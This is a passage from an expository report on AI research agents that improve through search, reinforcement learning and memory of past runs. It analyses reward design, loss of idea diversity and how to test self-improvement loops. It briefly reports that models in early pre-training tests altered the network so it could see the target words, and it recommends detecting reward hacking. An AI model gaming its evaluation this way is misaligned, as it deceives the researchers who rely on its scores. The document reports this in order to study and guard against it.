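For each idea, the executor has a language model write ten versions of the code change. If a version does not fit the original program, the executor sends the error back to the model, which gets up to two more tries. The executor takes the first version that fits, finds free GPUs and runs the program. If the program crashes, the idea gets no score, because the system does not debug crashes. A version that fits may also do something other than what the idea describes, so some scores may come from a different experiment.

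The executor works in two environments:

- **Pre-training.** The ideator has to speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. The problem comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a fixed quality (a validation loss of 3.28) in the shortest time on eight GPUs. During search and RL, each program trains for 25 minutes instead, and its reward is 1/loss.
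- **Post-training.** The ideator has to improve a GRPO program that trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The reward is the highest validation accuracy that the model reaches within a fixed time.

In early tests of the pre-training environment, models several times changed the network so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues therefore protected the evaluation code in both environments.

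The model that writes the code strongly affects whether an idea gets a score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got valid results for 84% of its own ideas in post-training and 90% in pre-training. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, those rates fell to 42% and 78%.

### Search with past results in the prompt

The search starts with a batch of new ideas, 50 for post-training or 80 for pre-training. In each later round, some prompts contain earlier ideas that beat the baseline, and the ideator has to combine their strengths. Other prompts contain a random sample of all earlier ideas, and the ideator has to propose something completely different. The prompts are split evenly between the two kinds at first, and the share of the first kind grows in later rounds.

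Si and colleagues ran this search for ten rounds with each of three models. The best results were:

| | Post-training accuracy | Pre-training time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human entry | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the post-training program in the second round. It removed two standard parts of GRPO, importance weighting and clipping, and then tuned the settings. The human entry comes from students in a Stanford course who had the same assignment. The difference of 0.6 points means little, since the search result is the highest of 500 scores on a single validation set.

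Claude 4.5 Opus found the pre-training program in the ninth round by combining changes to the network with better settings and averaging several saved versions of the model. The program takes 19.7 minutes, which is much faster than the baseline but still more than nine times as long as the human record of December 2025. Si and colleagues did not test whether any of the ideas work for larger models or other datasets.

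Including past results in the prompt helped. On pre-training, GPT-5 found a better program in three rounds of search than it did by proposing 240 ideas without seeing any results. But only Opus kept improving over the ten rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early even with more results in the prompt.

### Reinforcement learning on the same problems

Si and colleagues then used the executor's scores as rewards to train Qwen3-30B with GRPO. The prompt was always the same and contained the baseline program but no past results. In each round, the model proposed 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pre-training. Ideas that failed to run received a reward of 0. The two training runs tested roughly 10,000 and 8,700 ideas, compared with 500 and 800 in each search.

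| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, post-training | 0.253 | 0.343 (after 40 rounds) |
| Average reward, pre-training | 0.194 | 0.246 (after 68 rounds) |
| Best reward in a round | – | No upward trend in either environment |
| Pre-training ideas that used one of two favourite methods | 51 of 128 | 119 of 128 |

The two most common methods were replacing one standard way of normalising the network's signals with another (LayerNorm for RMSNorm) and averaging saved versions of the network. The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter in both environments, while the ideas stayed about the same length. In mathematics, by contrast, RL has often made models reason for longer.

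Si and colleagues report the rise in average pre-training reward as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. These losses are the reciprocals of the average rewards, 0.194 and 0.246, which include zeros for failed ideas. The baseline program has a loss of 3.255 and would earn 0.307. If a typical working idea scored about as well as the baseline, 63% of the ideas worked at the start and 80% at the end. That increase alone would explain the rise in average reward. The post-training figures allow the same explanation. Working ideas from the three search models averaged about 45% accuracy in post-training, and if working ideas scored the same here, the share that worked would have risen from 56% to 76%.

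RL may therefore have taught the model mainly which ideas the executor could implement. This is useful to know, but it is different from knowing which experiments are promising.

The reward scale encourages this, as the fixed range did in the leaf example. The best pre-training program that any of the models found in the search would have earned only 0.011 more than the baseline, while a crash lowers the reward by 0.307. Avoiding one crash therefore gains 27 times as much reward as finding that program.

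### Why the average rises and the best does not

As a made-up example, suppose the post-training model can generate two kinds of ideas. A safe idea always works and scores 0.50, a little above the baseline of 0.48. A bold idea scores 0.70 when it works but crashes nine times out of ten, so its average is only 0.07, counting crashes as zero.

If the model proposes both kinds equally often, the average reward is 0.285. Each safe idea then has an advantage of +0.215 before GRPO's division. A bold idea that works has +0.415, but each of the nine that crash has −0.285, so bold ideas average −0.215. Training makes them rarer, although they are the only ones that can reach 0.70:

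| Share of bold ideas | Average reward | Chance that a round of 256 ideas includes a score of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.285 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.457 | 92% |
| 1% | 0.496 | 23% |
| 0% | 0.500 | 0% |

The average score rises quickly at first, while the best score of each round hardly changes. The best score starts to worsen only when bold ideas have almost disappeared, so a developer who watches only these two curves could miss most of the collapse.

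The measurements by Si and colleagues fit this explanation. During the first 20 rounds of RL, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning worked less often than the 30% with the shortest. Longer reasoning probably leads to more complicated ideas, so a model that avoids crashes also learns to think less. The ideas from the search show a similar trade-off. In pre-training, ideas that only changed settings had a lower average loss than ideas that changed the algorithm, but the best algorithmic ideas were as good or better:

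| Ideator | Settings only: average and best loss | Algorithm: average and best loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 and 3.195 | 3.894 and 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 and 3.208 | 3.679 and 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 and 3.147 | 3.419 and 3.141 |

This is partly because the models proposed at least twice as many algorithmic ideas, so these had more chances to score very well. In post-training, Sonnet's best idea was a change of settings.

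The invented example suggests two remedies. One is to improve the executor. If the bold idea worked more than 71% of the time, its average score would exceed 0.50 and ordinary GRPO would favour it. The other is to change the objective. The upper-tail weighting in TTT-Discover, for example, can favour a rare high score over a reliable modest one.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses the result in a test question about what researchers should do next. GPT-OSS 120B chose improving the executor, which is the answer marked correct. Opus 4.5 chose improving the learning method because, according to the question, over 90% of ideas ran successfully. But that figure comes from Claude models implementing their own pre-training ideas. If the estimates above are right, only about 60% of Qwen's ideas ran at the start of RL, so execution was far from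 solved. Si and colleagues themselves recommend work on both the executor and the learning method.

### Three attempts to prevent the collapse

Si and colleagues tried three changes to the RL recipe, all in post-training, and stopped each run early when they saw no clear gain:

1. They added randomly chosen ideas from the previous round, with their results, to the prompt. This combines the two ways of using past results, but performance did not improve noticeably.
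2. They added a reward for length, with a maximum of 0.3. The reasoning no longer became shorter, but the total reward did not rise. The bonus was large compared with the 0.45 or so that a typical working idea earns, so the model could gain almost as much from writing more as from having a better idea.
3. They subtracted a penalty for sharing words with ideas from the previous round. The ideas stayed as varied as before by this measure, and the reward rose, but not much faster than without the penalty.

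These were short single runs, so such changes may still work. But the third has a more basic problem, because two descriptions of the same method can use different words.

In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this difference. They used RL to train a model to propose improvements to software such as recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. The reward came from a second model, the verifier, which predicted how useful each idea would be. During training, the model learned to describe the same few methods in many ways. Measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in method changed by 18% to 29%.

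On the training task, the average reward and the best reward among eight ideas both improved. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best of eight hardly changed. The model got better at proposing ideas from the most common family of methods and worse at proposing ideas from rarer families.

A more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse. Zou and colleagues compared three verifiers that correctly ranked 55%, 67% and 83% of pairs of ideas. The most common family made up 49.1% of the ideas with the least accurate verifier and 62.5% with the most accurate. If one family has a slightly higher average reward, an accurate verifier favors it in every round, and GRPO amplifies that small preference until the family dominates. More accurate outcome labels would therefore not have prevented the collapse.

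Their remedy labels each idea with its family and adjusts the reward:

corrected reward = reward − β × s × φ

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, φ measures how far the family's usual reward is above or below that of the average family, and β sets the strength of the correction. The best idea from each family keeps its original reward. If 60 of 128 proposals average saved versions of the model, all but the best of those 60 lose some of their reward, which reduces the incentive to propose more variants of the same idea.

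As a side effect, the formula can give a weaker idea more reward than the best idea in its family. This can happen in families with a low usual reward, where φ is negative, so the correction raises the reward of every idea except the best one.

### Experience from earlier tasks

Developers often want an agent to apply lessons from one project to the next without any training. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with five agents on nine families of machine learning tasks, including forecasting and finding the formula behind a dataset. Each family is a sequence of three to five related tasks, and the agent has 30 minutes per task. The paper compares agents that continue in the same session from task to task, keeping their files, results and conversation, with agents that start afresh on each task.

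Qin and colleagues convert all scores to a scale from 0 to 100. To measure search efficiency, they track the agent's best hidden test score so far and average it over the 30 minutes. The best score counts as zero until the agent submits a valid solution.

| Agent | Gain in search efficiency from experience | Gain in final score | Minutes to first valid solution, with and without experience |
|---|---|---|---|
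| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 9.5 and 18.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 7.7 and 16.3 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 7.7 and 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 | 6.1 and 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 8.4 and 9.2 |

Experience helped mostly at the start. After a quarter of the time, the best solutions from agents with experience scored 24.0 points higher on average, but by the end the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Kimi K3's gain came almost entirely from starting sooner. It saved 9.2 of the 30 minutes, which alone adds 22 points at its usual score of about 73.

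When Qin and colleagues counted only improvements on each run's first valid solution, the agents with experience did slightly worse than those without it in all five cases. The experienced agents could reuse working code and knew how to submit it, but their later experiments were no better. Experience again helped the agents carry out experiments but not choose them.

Only Sonnet 4.6's final score clearly improved, and two of the nine families account for 6.6 of the 7.6 points it gained. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose results varied between repeats by up to 0.75 points in final score and 7.1 points in search efficiency.

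To find out what kind of information helps, Qin and colleagues also replaced the continuous session with written notes. After each task, the agent recorded what it had learned, how sure it was and when the lesson should apply. Later agents received notes from related tasks, notes from unrelated tasks or none. On energy forecasting, related notes raised Sonnet's final score by 14.7 points over no notes, and unrelated notes raised it by 14.9. GPT-5.4 gained 5.0 points from related notes and 4.8 from unrelated ones. These figures are uncertain because there were only four tasks per agent, but they suggest that the notes helped by giving general advice on how to work rather than findings about the problem.

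### Anchoring on old lessons

Some notes narrowed the search through anchoring, which is fixation on an early piece of information. In one forecasting task, Sonnet received 21 notes that closely matched the dataset and named one type of model as the best known. It followed this advice and had a valid solution after 9 minutes, with an error of 0.588. With unrelated notes, it took 21 minutes but explored more widely and reached an error of 0.543. Without any notes, the error was 0.538.

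A correct lesson can also hurt results if the agent applies it too strictly. On its first task in another sequence, Opus 5 started a large set of experiments and ran out of time before submitting anything. It then wrote itself a rule to produce a valid solution within about three minutes. On a later task, it quickly trained a simple model on part of the data and submitted only twice, scoring 0.978. The version that started afresh combined eleven neural networks and scored 0.998. Other programs were using the same computer during these runs, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

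Notes worked better when the agent treated them as hypotheses. On a solar power task, the notes given to GPT-based Codex recommended combining a daily pattern with a model of the remaining variation. Codex checked the data, found a different number of measurements per day than in the earlier tasks, and adjusted the method. Its first solution had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 for an agent with unrelated notes.

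Coding agents make similar mistakes. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined software tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts without memory. When agents attempted these tasks with memory, there were 115 failures in which a stored solution had visibly misled them. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) also found cases in which agents made false assumptions based on notes that only superficially resembled the task.

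### How stored failures cause new ones

A failed run can be useful if the agent understands why it failed, but agents often draw the wrong conclusion. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) traced how agents turn failed runs into lessons, and found that they often left out the conditions under which an observation was made or stated it with more certainty than the evidence allowed. For instance, an agent might record "class weights do not help" from step 4 of the leaf run, although the evidence is a difference of 0.001 on one dataset. A later agent that reads the note will not test class weights, so the new logs will contain no evidence to correct the mistake.

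*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such an error can persist even after the note that introduced it is deleted. When an agent follows a wrong rule, the system saves the resulting run. The agent later reads that run and derives the same rule from the actions recorded in it.

They compared several kinds of memory with three models on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments, all in text-based simulations. The average success rates were:

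| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Past runs with their outcomes | 53.5% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Past runs, with advice written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

In the last method, the agent writes new advice from past runs when a task seems to need it and deletes the advice afterwards. In a direct test with two models on two of the benchmarks, deleting the advice always worked better than keeping it. The difference was 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks, but only 3 to 7 points for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next.

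Rules and summaries were still better than no memory on average, and past runs, including failed ones, helped more. The results are therefore a reason for caution about storing conclusions, but not about storing failed runs. The evidence that errors reproduced themselves in the way described is a correlation between old and new rules, which does not prove that mechanism.

Raw records can spread errors too. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to repeat the actions from runs included in their prompt. When researchers added errors to the stored runs of a driving agent, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

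### Do the logs or the training objectives fall short?

Logs may contain little information about which experiments are worth trying, or current training objectives may fail to extract the information that is there. Either could explain the RL results of Si and colleagues.

Some logs do help a model choose which experiments to try. In the study of 2,653 experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had to pick three of sixteen candidate experiments. Including records of earlier experiments from the same setting in its prompt reduced the possible gain it missed by 58%. In a longer test, it chose 24 experiments one after another, and the records raised the best improvement it found by 15.8%. Records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. More reasoning did not make up for a lack of records. On one setting, the strongest of 13 models without records ranked experiments less accurately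 than the weakest model with them.

Results in these records are easier to compare than those in most agents' logs, because all experiments in a setting start from the same program. The experiments also cover many different changes, whereas an agent's log contains only what the agent happened to try. The Codex runs that Yan and colleagues analysed contain hundreds of small adjustments and almost no returns to abandoned work. Whatever the training objective, a model trained on such logs can learn little about the choices the agent rarely or never made.

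Training can also teach a model which experiments to try. Zou and colleagues first fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model on successful changes from a software project's history, then trained the verifier on both successes and failures from the same history. In tests on a commercial recommender system, 68% of the model's first choices brought an improvement, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. The correction for variety raised the model's rate only to 69%, but it raised the chance of at least one success in three ideas from 79% to 83%. However, the other models had not trained on this project's history, and the history records engineers' work rather than the model's own experiments.

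The objective seems to be the larger problem. In the RL runs, the model learned from each experiment only through a single number that depended mostly on whether the code ran. A model that reads past results in its prompt also sees the idea behind each result and can compare it with others. But Si and colleagues used frontier models for the search and a much smaller model for RL, so part of the difference may come from the models. Nobody has tested the same model with the same log, once in its prompt and once as RL rewards.

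A developer can also train a model to judge ideas instead of proposing them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a system based on GPT-4.1 picked the better of two research ideas 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses RL to train models for the same task. Such a judge does not narrow the range of ideas as long as the developer uses it to rank proposals, not to reward the model that writes them. But it can only choose among the ideas it receives, so even a perfect judge will have little to choose from if 119 of 128 proposals are variants of two methods.

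## Testing whether the loop improves itself

Most of the agents described so far had only one round of training, and many learned from a stronger model's runs, so their results can't show whether a loop can sustain itself. The strong claim is that a model trained on its own logs produces better logs, which then train a better model, without any skill coming from a stronger model. *Frontis-MA1* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a lasting loop in which each new version also gets better at producing the next, and it doesn't claim to have built one.

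Call the starting model M₀ and its logs L₀. Training M₀ on L₀ gives M₁, which produces the logs L₁, and so on. A developer can measure three parts of the claim separately:

1. M₁ is a better research agent than M₀.
2. L₁ is better training data than L₀, so M₀ learns more from L₁ than from the same amount of L₀.
3. M₂ is better than M₁, and the gains continue in later rounds.

Experiments on research agents have mostly tested the first part. *AREX* (2026) tested something close to the second with agents that search the web. An agent trained on browsing runs attempted the same problems again, and its developers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new runs they accepted. This copy scored 57.1 on the BrowseComp benchmark, compared with 52.3 for a copy trained on the original runs, so the improved agent produced better training material than it had learned from. However, the experiment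 was preliminary, with one result per setting, and the selection of accepted runs may explain part of the gain.

### Why repeated self-training stalls

Expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017 for the board game Hex, alternates between search and imitation. A tree search guided by a neural network finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to imitate these moves, which makes the next search stronger. The improvement comes from the computation used for search, so the method doesn't need a better player to imitate.

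STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies a similar loop to language models. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the developer fine-tunes it on the solutions that reach the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, the developer gives it the correct answer and prompts it to write reasoning that leads to that answer. The next round repeats the process with the improved model.

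A research agent can use search as expert iteration does. Several hundred steps of search may find a program that the model would rarely write in one draft, and training can teach the model to write such programs directly. STaR's hints are harder to copy because nobody knows the best answer to an open research problem.

Without search or hints, the filter can keep only what the model already does occasionally. Suppose a developer makes 50 attempts at each task, and that training on the successes triples the success rate on every kind of task (the numbers are invented):

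| Success rate per attempt in the first round | Tasks with at least one success, first round | Tasks with at least one success, second round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 7% |

The loop makes progress here because training on the solved tasks also helps the model with the unsolved ones. Without this transfer, the model would solve hardly any new tasks in the second round and would only become more reliable at those it could already solve.

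Imitation may stop producing improvements sooner than RL does. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained software agents for two rounds with guidance from a teacher model and compared several training methods from the same starting point in each round. In the second round, RL alone did nearly as well as the full method, which combines RL with imitation, while imitation alone fell behind. The task selection also had to change between rounds, because an old selection missed tasks that had come within the student's reach.

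### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

RL might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model choose its existing good solutions more often. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts at a problem succeed, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL often raised pass@1 but did not raise pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered it.

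An invented example shows how training can raise a model's average success rate while the model stops solving some tasks. M₀ solves half of the tasks in 30% of its attempts and the other half in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the easier half to 80%. It also raises the rate to 5% on half of the harder tasks, but the model no longer solves the rest because it has stopped trying the methods that worked on them.

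| Attempts per task | Tasks solved at least once by M₀ | Tasks solved at least once by M₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 41% |
| 8 | 55% | 58% |
| 32 | 74% | 70% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 75% |

M₁ is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, but it is worse for a developer who makes 256 attempts per task to collect the next training set, because its logs contain no success on a quarter of the tasks. A loop can therefore raise the average score in one round and leave the next round with less to learn from.

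*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* attributes the limit to problems on which every attempt fails, since these give RL nothing to reinforce. The paper counts an ability as new only if the trained model solves problems that the original could not solve with the same large number of attempts. It argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can produce new abilities, but that some outside structure is necessary first. Who provides that structure matters for the strong claim. Easier tasks written by a stronger model would count as help, but the stored programs in *AceGRPO* would not, because those easier starting points come from the model's own earlier attempts.

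The distinction between new and existing ability also depends on what counts as one attempt. Suppose a research run needs ten good decisions in a row and the model makes each one correctly half the time. A run then succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 256 runs is only 22%. If RL makes the model choose the same good options 90% of the time, 35% of runs succeed. The model now completes runs that it almost never completed before, even though it has learned nothing new at the level of single decisions.

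With noisy scores, a large k also lets in lucky programs unless the developer confirms each success on new data.

The experimental evidence is mixed. A simple preference for common solutions does not easily explain TTT-Discover's fastest GPU kernel, although the untrained model could not build on earlier programs. In the RL runs by Si and colleagues, only the average quality of ideas improved.

### What happens after several rounds

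Repeatedly training a model on its own output can make the output less varied, an effect known as model collapse. Rare outputs disappear first because a limited sample may not include them, and the next model can't learn what isn't in its training data.

Suppose several methods solve a task equally well, and the model uses each one as often as it appears in its training runs. The developer keeps three random successful runs per task in each round. If m earlier runs stay in the training set, the chance that two attempts use different methods changes on average by the factor

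1 − 3 / (m + 3)²

If the developer always discards the old runs, m is 0 and the chance falls by a third each round, leaving 13% of the original variety after five rounds. If the developer keeps all earlier runs, 57% remains, and later rounds change that little. Keeping old logs takes far fewer resources than producing new ones, but it also preserves old mistakes.

Fresh experimental results protect in a different way. The computer's replies are the only part of the log that the model does not write, and they can contradict a claim that the model would otherwise repeat. But supervised fine-tuning uses these replies only as context, so they affect training mainly through the choice of runs and the model's responses to the replies.

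Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, ran three full rounds on household and crafting tasks in text-based simulations. In each round, the current model produced fresh runs and then trained on them. The table shows average success rates across two model sizes and three test sets, calculated from their results:

| Training method | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
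| Rejection sampling | 52% | 53% | 54% | 53% |
| GRPO on stored runs | 52% | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| SDPO | 52% | 60% | 61% | 54% |
| OEL | 52% | 61% | 59% | 47% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 52% | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 52% | 66% | 70% | 73% |

Rejection sampling made little progress but did not collapse. SDPO and OEL are forms of self-distillation, in which a copy of the model acts as the teacher. The teacher sees a summary of what the finished run revealed. The student learns to make the same predictions without the summary, then becomes the teacher for the next round. With both methods, performance improved at first and then declined, even though every round used new responses from the environment.

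One likely cause is that training the student to act without a summary also made it worse at using one. When Jin and colleagues gave each version the same tasks and summaries, the later versions made worse use of the summaries. ReSAIL penalizes the student when its predictions with the summary drift from the teacher's. It also concentrates training on the steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most.

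The two changes have different effects over time. With OEL and the smaller model on familiar household tasks, selecting steps raised success from 54.9% to 66.4% in the first round, but only from 47.4% to 50.5% in the third. The penalty lowered success slightly in the first round, to 52.9%, but raised it to 64.3% in the third. A developer who tested only the first round would have kept the selection and dropped the penalty.

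With ReSAIL, the agents kept improving for three rounds without a stronger model demonstrating the tasks. This is evidence that such a loop can work, but the gains with OEL shrank from 14 points to 4 and then 3. The tasks also have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike most research.

Some developers start each round of training from the same earlier checkpoint, so that damage to the weights does not accumulate. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a project on agents that operate computers, does this for every round of fine-tuning. Errors in the data can still pass from one round to the next.

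### Who supplied the skill?

To judge a claim of self-improvement, a reader has to check every place where a stronger model could have helped. Besides the obvious case of the training runs, a stronger model could have written tasks, judged steps or chosen the states from which RL begins.

In *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), for example, the agent learns by RL from its own actions, but it takes each action from a situation that GPT-4o-mini reached in an earlier run. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher for fine-tuning and then lets the student run complete experiments of its own.

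| Work | Source of the tasks | Who produced the training runs | Who or what judged them | Full rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-5 | Mainly GPT-5; Qwen3-32B in one variant | Evaluation programs by GPT-5 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Nine quick machine learning tasks | GPT-4o-mini, then the model itself from GPT-4o-mini's states | Measured change in score | 1 |
| *Frontis-MA1* | Automated pipeline, mostly from Kaggle data | GLM-4.7 and 651 examples by Qwen3-30B, then the model itself | Task graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and o3-mini | 1 |
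| Du, Shi and colleagues | Kaggle competitions and scientific papers, partly converted by agents | Other models, mainly GLM-5.2 for machine learning, then the model itself | Task graders | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Twelve MLE-bench competitions | The model itself | Hidden test labels, with partial credit | 1 per task |
| *AceGRPO* | 134 Kaggle-style tasks | The model itself | Position among human competitors | 1 |
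| Si and colleagues | Two research problems | Qwen3-30B for ideas, an executor for code | Measured results | 1 per problem |

A full round here means collecting new logs with the trained model and training on them. None of these projects reports a second round. Rounds are harder to count in RL because the model makes new attempts after every update, so the 400 training steps of *AceGRPO* could count as 400 very small rounds. *AceGRPO* comes closest to the strong claim for research agents, since no teacher wrote its solutions. But its fine-tuning comparison used successful attempts from the whole RL run, so it does not show whether later logs were better training data than earlier ones.

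*MLExpert* is useful because Du, Shi and colleagues report the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite after each stage:

| Stage | Source of the runs | Medals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning on general coding and tool use | StepFun's collection | 47.0% |
| Fine-tuning on machine learning and science | GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max | 62.1% |
| RL | The model itself | 72.7% |

Imitation accounts for 24.2 of the 34.8 points gained and RL for 10.6. The RL stage divides each run into windows, each containing everything the model did between two experimental results. All the text in a window gets the same reward: −1 if the model's actions cause an error, −0.4 for a valid submission below medal level, 1 for bronze or silver, and 2 for gold. The reward rises by 0.2 if the submission is better than the previous valid one and falls by 0.2 if it is worse. In the leaf run, step 3 would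 earn −0.2, because it missed the medal threshold (−0.4) but improved on the first program (+0.2).

GRPO and a second common RL method, both of which rewarded complete runs, reached 56.1% and 60.6%, slightly below the model before RL. Practice on its own runs thus helped the model only with a suitable reward, if at all. The medal rate of *Frontis-MA1*'s larger model had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across three evaluations. If *MLExpert*'s results vary as much, the 10.6-point difference is less than two standard errors. The RL also started from a model that had learned from its teachers, so the result does not show how much the original model could have improved on its own.

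Several projects in other fields ran more than one round, but most had outside help. *SWE-growth* used a teacher in both rounds. In *AutoMaster* (2026), an agent studies the student's scores and runs after each round, then writes instructions for a teacher model and chooses among the teacher's demonstrations. *Qwen-CUA* adds new runs by people and updated teachers between rounds, and warns against reading its progress as a controlled trend. Ding's relabelling loop used the student's own runs in its later rounds but relied on other models to rewrite and check the goals.

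*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) uses fewer outside inputs. The model writes its own problems and checks them, and the teacher is a running average of recent versions of the student. The average keeps short-lived changes out of the training signal. But if a lasting error affects both the problems and the checks, nothing outside the model corrects it. Running experiments gives research agents an outside check on such errors, provided that the grader is sound.

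In his dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) reports that a model can also generate text that improves its own pretraining when the amount of human text is fixed, without using an existing instruction-tuned model as a teacher. This meets the condition about stronger models, but for general language ability rather than for deciding which experiment to run.

Outsiders can rarely run the missing second round themselves because few projects release their trained weights. *Frontis-MA1* checked five projects with trained machine learning agents in July 2026 and found downloadable weights only for its own.

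### Benchmark runs in the training data

Contamination means that a model has seen test tasks or their solutions during training. MLE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks come from Kaggle, where participants often publish their solutions. Published agent runs on the benchmark are a new source of contamination, since each contains the task, working code and sometimes a score. OpenSciDER-SFT-8K, for example, includes such runs.

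*Frontis-MA1* and *MLExpert* exclude tasks that overlap with MLE-bench from their training sets. This does not remove what the original model or its teachers learned earlier. A teacher that remembers a winning Kaggle solution may use the same approach on a similar training task, and the student can learn that approach without seeing the test task.

Comparing a model's scores before and after training does not remove the effect of remembered solutions. Suppose M₀ remembers winning solutions to four of the 22 tasks in MLE-bench Lite, but coding errors stop it from submitting two of them. If training removes these errors, M₁ wins two more medals and its score rises by 9 percentage points. This gain comes from applying better coding to remembered solutions, so it is not evidence that the model has become better at research.

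Running the loop can also contaminate the benchmark. A developer who evaluates M₁ on a benchmark may be tempted to add the successful runs to L₁. Even if those runs are left out, using the same benchmark after every round to choose settings or checkpoints gradually fits the loop to the test. The test tasks should therefore be newer than the training data of every model involved, and their logs should stay out of all later training. Changing the names in an old task is a weaker safeguard because the model may still recognise the data.

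### A test that would settle the claim

A decisive test would begin with one fixed model and use no stronger model in training. People could write the tasks and graders, provided that every version of the model gets the same ones. The model would have to write its own summaries and criticisms of its runs. A stronger model could help with the final evaluation, as long as its verdicts stay out of the training data.

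The test would need at least three rounds. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on familiar household tasks, OEL improved through the second round for both model sizes, then fell well below its first-round result in the third.

The developer would compare the loop with two alternatives:

- **Plain search.** M₀ receives all the compute that the loop spent on collecting runs and training, but uses it for more attempts at the test tasks.
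- **Old logs.** M₀ keeps producing the training runs in every round. The developer trains on the same number of runs as in the loop, so a difference would show that the improved models produce better logs.

Whether training beats search depends on how often the developer will use the trained model. Suppose each of three rounds takes 1,000 runs at 10 GPU-hours each, plus 500 GPU-hours for training. The three rounds then take 31,500 GPU-hours in total. Spread over 50 test tasks, the same compute would allow 63 extra attempts per task, which might help more than a modest improvement in the model. Over 5,000 tasks, it would allow less than one extra attempt per task. A fair report would state the number of tasks above which training is a better use of compute than search.

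For the old-logs comparison, the developer also has to choose whether to match the number of successful runs or the number of attempts. Both results are useful, but matching successful runs isolates the quality of the logs, because it measures how instructive each success is. If attempts are matched instead, the result also reflects how much more often M₁ succeeds.

The developer should repeat the whole loop with different training seeds, because small differences in the first round affect all the data that follow. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ requires about

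16 × (σ / δ)²

repetitions of each method, where σ is the standard deviation between repetitions. If σ is 6 percentage points, a gain of 12 points requires 4 repetitions, and a gain of 6 points requires 16. Later rounds may add only 3 or 4 points, so three seeds would almost never be enough to confirm them unless the results vary much less. More test tasks would reduce the part of the variation that comes from evaluation.

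The developer should report average scores alongside pass@k, with k as large as the number of attempts in a normal search. If the average rises while pass@k falls, the model is concentrating on fewer solutions and will have less to learn from in the next round. Counting the distinct methods in the logs would give an earlier warning. The developer should also use a separate detector to check successful runs for reward hacking.

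At least one problem should have no ready metric. The developer could give M₀, M₃ and the plain search the same time, compute and research question, with the question written after the original model's training. Experts would compare the papers without knowing which system wrote them, which avoids one weakness of the NeurIPS experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. They should also check the code and experimental records, since a loop might improve the writing more than the research. One question wouldn't give a reliable average, but it could show whether M₃ chooses better experiments without a score to optimize.
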